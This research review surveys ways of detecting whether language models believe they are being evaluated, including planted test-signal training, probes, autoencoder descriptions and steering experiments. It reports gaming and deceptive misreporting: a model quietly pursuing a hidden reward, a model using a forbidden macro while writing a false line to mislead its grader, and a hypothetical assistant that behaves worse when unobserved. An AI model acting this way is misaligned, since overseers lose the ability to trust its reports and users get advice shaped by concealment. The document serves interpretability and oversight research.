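They first trained Qwen on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add this sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen learned to do the same, but it also discussed tests and the sign at length in its reasoning. The researchers then had another model edit out those passages and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning with remarks about test-like questions fell from 10.1% in the original Qwen to 3.4%. Remarks about a user's intention to test the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

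The sign depends strongly on the system prompt. It appeared in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in 94% when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated. The exam format alone therefore does not explain the sign.

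The sign mostly tracks recognition of exam questions, so it is still an imperfect label for the suspicions that worry auditors. The planted model added the sign 72% of the time when the original Qwen had remarked that a question looked like a test question, compared with 17% elsewhere. It added the sign only 11% of the time when the original had suspected that the user was testing it, compared with 24% elsewhere.

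The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They compared ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the output of the Jacobian lens (which estimates which words an activation makes more likely), and an activation oracle. They asked the oracle, in several wordings, whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They built all of these tools on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign meant. For each tool, the table gives the AUC of the version with the highest median, at the last token before the model starts to reason. Guessing would score 0.5.

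| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (tasks with hints of a test) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores are inflated, because they come from the best of many versions. The researchers also tried 12 directions unrelated to tests at the same position, and the 95th percentile of those directions' scores was 0.69, higher than the best probe's median. The oracle's training seems to have added little, since an ordinary copy of Qwen given the same activations and the same choice of questions reached 0.58. BBH also has a shortcut, because whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

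Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable, even on a model that responds to conspicuous cues. That seems right for these tools, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the information was missing from the activations or present in a form the tools could not detect. A probe trained on the planted model's own signs would help settle that. The comparison did not include a natural language autoencoder, the tool behind Anthropic's results.

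### Does the belief affect behaviour?

A probe can detect a difference between tests and real use even if the model doesn't act on that difference. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every probe distinguished real users' messages from test prompts with an AUC above 0.7. The two groups of prompts also differ in style and subject, so this result doesn't establish that the models have a belief about whether they are being tested.

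The probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in most it was no higher than for a random direction. There was little variation to correlate, though, because at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign of awareness. Steering four of the models toward the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction made three of them, Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models, talk about tests more.

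Donnelly and colleagues found a sharper contrast with a direction from the same 16 pairs. Just before the reasoning began, the direction predicted the sign no better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.49. Yet adding it across six layers raised the sign's frequency on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency on BBH from 63% to 38%. This is the reverse of the result for area LIP, whose activity predicted monkeys' choices well but seemed unnecessary for them when researchers silenced the area. Steering can push a signal far beyond its usual range, so the signal's effects under steering may differ from its effects in an ordinary conversation.

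Researchers also disagree about whether test awareness changes the behaviour of ordinary models. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour, but in different directions in different models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed written remarks about tests in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

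### Turning a reward into a penalty

An autoencoder offers a more specific intervention, because researchers can edit a description and convert the change back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in an experiment where the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a line of code that awarded 0.2 points for an even one. The model always gave an odd number without that line. When the line was included, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to descriptions of its activations, even numbers earned a reward and the situation might be a test.

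The researchers took the description $z$ of the activation at the end of the reward code, where mentions of the reward were strong. They changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout to get an edited description $z'$, and had the reconstructor $R$ turn both into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation $h$ at that single token:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

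The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. To reduce noise, they averaged the vector over five descriptions and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

The edit changed only whether even numbers were good or bad and contained no request for odd ones, yet the answer changed accordingly. This suggests that information about the reward influenced the choice of number, and it is stronger evidence of such influence than most decoders provide. However, the line of code was in the prompt, so the verbalizer could have recovered the information from there.

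The result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt, including to the size of the reward, affected how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers in the first place. The researchers call the set-up a toy setting and could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

A simple variation would test whether the edit works through its meaning. If the code rewarded odd numbers instead, changing "reward" to "penalty" should make the model more likely to give an even number, against the user's request. If it still gave odd numbers, the vector would probably be making the model more obedient or less sensitive to the code.

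### How much the edited words matter

In a similar experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked properly only about half the time. Some completions were garbled, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat.

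This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

Successful steering does not show that the original description was accurate. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to shorten the reasoning of a small Qwen model. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to question its work, Vitenko replaced the end of the description with a prediction that the model would carry on. The average difference gave a single direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks cut generated text on a set of school maths problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. Yet one of the descriptions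 quoted a sentence the model had never written. Vitenko did not test whether the descriptions were needed, and a reconstructor given two handwritten sentences might produce an equally good direction.

### Reasoning in a single pass

A model that has to answer without writing any steps reasons in a single pass. If it considers a grader then, the thought could appear only in its activations. Mathematics is a convenient test because researchers can at least judge whether a described method fits the problem.

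Bazzani and Mossing told Qwen3-8B to reply to maths problems with just a number, and had a verbalizer describe the activation immediately before that number. They gave credit if any of five descriptions mentioned a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer. But the model may have used a different technique, and a verbalizer that had recovered the problem from the activation could guess a plausible one.

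Another 2026 test looked for that kind of guessing in public autoencoders. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems in a competition mathematics set. Before correct answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at working that might have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a coherent chain of reasoning. Before wrong answers, the figures were 14% and about 1%. The researchers also had a language model write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten fakes as from the real description.

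One problem asked for the smallest $n$ such that $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest is 561. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

That result alone does not prove that the description had found the cause of the error. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for the same treatment, vectors made for the problem being tested corrected 11 answers, and vectors made for a different problem corrected 10. Adding almost any vector seems to have been enough to change an unstable wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their reward edit with a random vector, but a vector from an unrelated edit would be a stricter control.

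### From a belief to an objective

Even an accurate report that a model believes it is being tested is weak evidence about the model's objectives. An honest model may notice a contrived scenario and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden objective, and a decoder reports test awareness in 80% of those and 60% of the rest. A report of test awareness would then raise the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 1% to only about 1.3%.

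Some reports about graders come closer to describing an aim. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader. But the false line was in the script, so an ordinary reader could have drawn the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing mention cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which descriptions referred to a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output. Input recovery is a weaker explanation for those cases, but a verbalizer might still infer a grader from a familiar kind of task.

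To connect a belief to an objective, an auditor has to know whether the belief changed what the model did, and autoencoders' descriptions have so far been a poor guide to that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood put pressure on two small models, for example by telling them that most people in a survey had chosen option C. A simple classifier could predict the model's answer from the descriptions almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, but it could hardly predict whether the pressure had changed the answer. With the survey prompt, its AUC for one of the models was 0.58, about the same as that of a classifier that saw only the answer. A probe on the same activations reached 0.86, so the activations contained information about the influence that the descriptions mostly left out.

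Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B misleading hints and had a judge decide from the descriptions whether the hint caused each wrong answer. After the first 100 rounds, neither more training nor their improved design raised the score. They also cite a second 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools, including autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

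Auditors may therefore have to change the belief themselves and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, two airline assistants might both recognise tests, but one gives the same honest advice everywhere while the other promotes vouchers only when it thinks nobody is checking. A decoder that detects test awareness would produce the same output for both. If researchers kept the test conversation the same but steered both assistants away from believing it was a test, only the second should start recommending vouchers. Steering it towards that belief in a realistic conversation should make it stop. Steering with directions from unrelated edits should have neither effect.

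That would show that the second assistant's advice depends on whether it believes someone is checking. The assistant might still be following a narrow habit learned from training conversations labelled as tests. To find out, researchers could introduce a form of checking that never appeared in its training, such as a customer who says a consumer group will review the advice. If the assistant then recommended the refund, but went back to vouchers when it learned that the review had been cancelled, it would be adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. A hidden objective would explain that much better than a habit would.
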